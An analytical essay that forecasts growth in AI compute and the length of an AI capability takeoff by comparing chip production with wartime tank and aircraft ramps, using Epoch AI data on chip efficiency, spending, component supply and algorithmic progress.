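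Growth may still be slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has started shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. An older Epoch AI dataset shows the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing 2.3x a year since 2019. That rate would bring 12-fold growth in three years, so 2.5x a year looks like a reasonable baseline.

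### Three years of growth

The table starts from that baseline. The copied multipliers and the speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.2 come from the robot forecast by Denain and Rivière.

| Reading of the record | Annual multiplier of additions | Growth in yearly additions over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 2.5x | 16-fold |
| Copy Soviet tanks | 1.9x | 7-fold |
| Copy American fighters | 2.8x | 22-fold |
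| Copy American tanks | 4.5x | 91-fold |
| Speed up the trend by 1.4 | 3.5x | 43-fold |
| Speed up the trend by 2.2 | 5.5x | 166-fold |

Copying a wartime growth rate into a projection ignores the chip industry's current growth. A wartime rate below 2.5x a year therefore slows the projection, even though the forecaster used the war to represent a surge in demand. Multiplying the current trend by the wartime speed-up always gives faster growth, because output accelerated in all the historical cases. Soviet tank production, for example, gives 7-fold growth if the forecaster copies its wartime rate and 48-fold growth if the forecaster multiplies the trend by its speed-up of 1.45.

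Using the January figure of 3.3x a year as the baseline for additions would have changed these results substantially. The range from the speed-ups would have been 99- to 383-fold, more than twice as high as it is now, even though the wartime evidence has not changed since January. Copying a wartime ramp gives the same projection with either baseline, but copying the American fighter ramp would have counted as a slowdown in January, whereas it now counts as a slight speed-up.

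Scaling the continuous growth rate of American fighter production, as in the pump example, would give AI compute growth of 69x a year, which is too fast to be a useful projection.

### More chips and better chips

The wartime figures count tanks and aircraft, but H100-equivalents rise with both the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Applying the 2.8x figure directly to AI compute assumes that chips stop improving, which makes the projection too low.

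To correct this, a forecaster can divide the present growth rate by the yearly improvement in chips. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI:

2.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.9x a year

Spending on chips would have to grow at roughly this rate to sustain the present trend. The rate is almost exactly the wartime growth rate of Soviet tank production, so applying the slowest of the copied rates no longer reduces projected compute growth below the trend.

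The improvement of 1.3x a year may be too low. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times more cost-effective, an improvement of about 1.5x a year if nine years separate the two. Dividing 2.5 by 1.5 gives growth of 1.7x a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at the same rate, 70% a year. But comparing one flagship chip with another overstates what the average buyer gains.

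Growth is lower still when measured by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's shipments between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 grew about 1.6x a year by number and 2.6x by computing capacity, so capacity per chip rose about 1.65x a year. The same pattern appears over a shorter period for Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined capacity doubled because newer models made up more of the total.

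Spending seems a better match for wartime output than the number of chips. A newer AI processor often contains more silicon and memory than an older one, so a chip count leaves out some of the extra factory work, just as an aircraft count does when production shifts from trainers to bombers. But spending also rises when chip companies increase their profit margins.

The next table combines the wartime rates for physical output with the improvement in chips. Each entry shows how much the compute added per year grows over three years.

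| Wartime rate | Chips do not improve | 1.3x better per dollar | 1.65x better per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 7-fold | 15-fold | 31-fold |
| 2.8x | 22-fold | 48-fold | 99-fold |
| 4.5x | 91-fold | 200-fold | 410-fold |

With the middle column's correction, copying gives 15- to 200-fold growth, a range that contains the 43- to 166-fold growth from the speed-ups. The speed-up results need no correction, because dividing the trend by 1.3, applying a speed-up and then multiplying by 1.3 again gives the same number. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two methods therefore came from comparing chips of rising quality with a plain count of weapons.

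H100-equivalents can also miss improvements because they measure only theoretical peak speed. Over roughly the past year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI. A forecast of how much work AI could do, rather than how large a model someone could train, should therefore allow for a larger yearly gain in quality, perhaps 2.3x per dollar instead of 1.3x.

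### Installed compute and its cost

Growth in additions still has to become growth in the installed total. If additions stay on trend through 2026, the world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, including 33 million added during it. After three more years with an annual multiplier *m* for additions, the total in millions would be

53 + 33 × (*m* + *m*² + *m*³)

If additions keep growing at 2.5x a year, the installed total also grows 16-fold. If the trend is sped up by a factor of 2.2, additions grow 166-fold and the total grows 127-fold. Applying the same speed-up directly to the total, which tripled in 2025, would give 6.6x a year and 287-fold growth, more than twice the correct figure. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but this matters little while most chips are less than two years old.

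The next table gives both the total and the cost. The copied rates include the 1.3x yearly improvement in chips, which is also the only price change assumed. Spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026.

| Reading of the record | Multiplier of additions | Growth in installed total by end of 2029 | Spending in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in additions | 1.0x | 3-fold | $0.5 trillion |
| Present trend | 2.5x | 16-fold | $7 trillion |
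| Copy Soviet tanks | 2.5x | 16-fold | $7 trillion |
| Speed up the trend by 1.4 | 3.5x | 38-fold | $20 trillion |
| Copy American fighters | 3.6x | 42-fold | $22 trillion |
| Speed up the trend by 2.2 | 5.5x | 127-fold | $76 trillion |
| Copy American tanks | 5.9x | 151-fold | $91 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. The spending in the last two rows would take up most of that by 2029, so those rows cannot be realistic unless AI has already made the world economy several times larger. American tank production started from almost nothing, but AI investment already takes almost 1% of world output, so it could rise only about a hundredfold even if the world bought nothing else.

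Even the present trend looks demanding. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. If the trend continued, annual spending would reach that amount by 2029 and pass Davidson's cap of 10% of today's world output in 2030. If spending instead grew 70% a year, as it has at the big cloud companies, it would reach about $5 trillion in 2029.

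These costs are probably too low for the faster rows, because a rush for scarce chips would raise their price. However, the $1 trillion already pays for some of the capacity for the next few years. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some of this spending is for chips that start running the same year, but a lot of it is set-up cost.

### Capacity that AI already uses

AI chips can also grow by taking factory capacity from other products, but only until they have all of it. Suppose that the capacity for some essential part grows 1.25x a year, Davidson's guess for chip production as a whole, and that each unit of capacity yields 1.3x more compute every year. The most that yearly additions of AI compute can grow in three years is then

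1.25³ × 1.3³ / AI's present share of capacity

| AI's present share | Maximum growth in additions over three years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43-fold |
| 25% | 17-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 5-fold |

AI compute could stay on its present trend for three years only if AI chips currently use no more than about 27% of the capacity. A 1.4-fold speed-up would require a share of 10% or less, and a 2.2-fold speed-up would require less than 3%.

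AI's share of supply varies by component, and it is already high for the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI attributes about 38% of that memory's supply in the last quarter of 2024 to uses other than the AI chips it tracks. That leaves around 62% for those chips, so giving them the entire supply would have raised their output only 1.6-fold. Some of the 38% was probably for AI as well, since Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect.

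Processor production seems to have more room. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that memory and advanced packaging, rather than processors, had limited the output of AI chips in 2025. One American export rule already treats this capacity as shared. Companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must show that the sales won't reduce the supply available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

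But 1.25x a year is far too low for at least one of these parts. If TSMC met the forecast of 80,000 packaged wafers a month by the end of 2025, its packaging capacity doubled each year on average from August 2023, as American military aircraft output did during the war. At that pace, AI compute could stay on its present trend without taking capacity from anything else, since 2 × 1.3 is 2.6x a year. Growth would then be limited by whichever part expanded most slowly.

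### Length of takeoff

Training compute has to supply whatever part of Davidson's 10,000-fold rise in effective compute does not come from better algorithms. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year and the largest training run uses *m* times as much compute, closing the gap takes

years = ln 10,000 / (ln *a* + ln *m*)

The table assumes that the largest training run grows as fast as yearly additions do. In the last column, algorithms improve 3x a year at first, and research speeds up steadily to five times its initial pace as the gap closes.

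| Growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year | Algorithms speed up from 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.9x | 5.3 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5x (present trend) | 4.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.8x | 4.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 3.5x | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 4.5x | 3.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
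| 5.5x | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

Growth of 5.5x a year adds 24 times as much compute in the third year as growth of 1.9x. But if algorithms improve 3x a year, takeoff at the slower rate lasts only 1.6 times as long. This is partly because compute grows exponentially, so doubling the annual multiplier adds a fixed amount to the speed of takeoff instead of doubling it. Algorithms also keep improving regardless of how fast factories expand. On the present trend, takeoff lasts 4.6 years, during which compute grows 66-fold and algorithms improve about 150-fold, for a combined 10,000-fold increase. Raising compute growth from 2.5x to 5x a year would shorten takeoff by only about a quarter.

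The size of the gap affects takeoff length more than the choice of wartime figure does. Davidson's plausible range for the gap, 10-fold to 100 million-fold, gives takeoffs of 1.1 to 9.1 years on the present trend. Better evidence about the gap would therefore improve a forecast of takeoff length more than more accurate tank production figures would.

The no-growth row assumes that training runs never get larger, which would not follow from a freeze in chip output. If chip additions stayed at their 2026 level, the installed total would still rise. If training compute rose in proportion to that total, takeoff would last about 6.9 years instead of 8.4, or slightly more than 6.9 if many old chips wore out. In the rows where additions grow, using the installed total changes takeoff by less than two months.

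### Faster algorithmic progress

AI that helps with its own research shortens takeoff and reduces the effect of chip production. If algorithms improve 3x a year throughout, raising compute growth from 1.9x to 5.5x shortens takeoff by two years. The same increase shortens it by about 14 months if algorithms improve 6x a year, and by about eight months if research speeds up. Factories also have less time to respond in a shorter takeoff.

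The table treats algorithms and compute as independent, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI expects slower compute growth to lead to fewer experiments and fewer new algorithms. Suppose half of today's 3x algorithmic improvement depends on growth in compute for experiments, and that this half rises and falls with overall compute growth. Takeoff would then last 5.8 years if compute grew at 1.9x and 2.8 years if it grew at 5.5x, a wider range than in the table. If compute didn't grow at all, takeoff would last about 17 years.

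This dependence makes the wartime figures matter more, but an automated researcher might need fewer experiments to find an improvement. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger once AI does most of the research. The 17-year figure is hard to believe in any case, because researchers could move chips from other work to experiments even if the total supply stopped growing.

### Whether chips could keep a wartime pace

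A sceptic would first point out that wartime governments could turn to car makers and other manufacturers with buildings, tools and trained workers, whereas a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Ordinary factories could not switch to making advanced processors, so meeting a surge in demand would require new equipment. Much of that equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which Epoch AI says takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. Delivery takes up most of the two years needed to upgrade an existing plant.

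A two-year delay before wartime growth begins removes much of its benefit. Suppose compute stays on its trend of 2.5x a year for two years and then grows 5.5x a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, takeoff lasts 3.8 years, about nine months less than on the present trend. Growth of 5.5x a year from the start of takeoff would have saved 15 months. If AI speeds up algorithmic research as in the last column of the table, takeoff is nearly over when the new capacity arrives.

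Permits could lengthen the wait. US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be much less of an obstacle in the current political climate. Chip makers also lack wartime governments' power to decide which customers go without.

An optimist can answer that the chip industry has already grown at these rates in peacetime. The amount of AI compute being added rose roughly sixfold in 2023, faster than any wartime multiplier in Denain and Rivière's table, though better chips and a small starting base account for part of that. Google's chip shipments rose 65% in one quarter of 2026, compared with a 52% rise in War Department deliveries in the spring of 1942. One quarter's shipments of one product are weak evidence, since shipments jump when a new model arrives, but the growth in packaging capacity lasted for years.

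The optimist's better argument is that AI able to do most work would counter the shortages and cuts in orders that ended the wartime ramps. It would relieve the shortage of people to design plants, plan deliveries and eventually build things, and it would be valuable enough to keep demand rising. If AI could do a large part of the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, spending $20 trillion a year on chips might pay for itself, and companies could afford to order several plants at once.

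This argument is convincing for packaging and memory, which depend less on the machines that take longest to obtain. It is weaker for processors in the first two years, because even a very rich customer would have to wait for ASML to build the equipment. AI could shorten the wait for processors by finding ways to make more of them in existing plants, but the wartime record is little help in estimating by how much. Aircraft makers became more productive partly by replacing craft methods with assembly lines, whereas chip plants are already highly automated.

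Money could also run short before the factories reach their limit. Spending the $20 trillion makes sense only after AI can do much of the world's work, but companies would have to order the plants years earlier. On the present trend, they will spend about $2 trillion in 2027 and $4 trillion in 2028, and lenders would have to judge from what AI can do in those years whether to fund a faster expansion.
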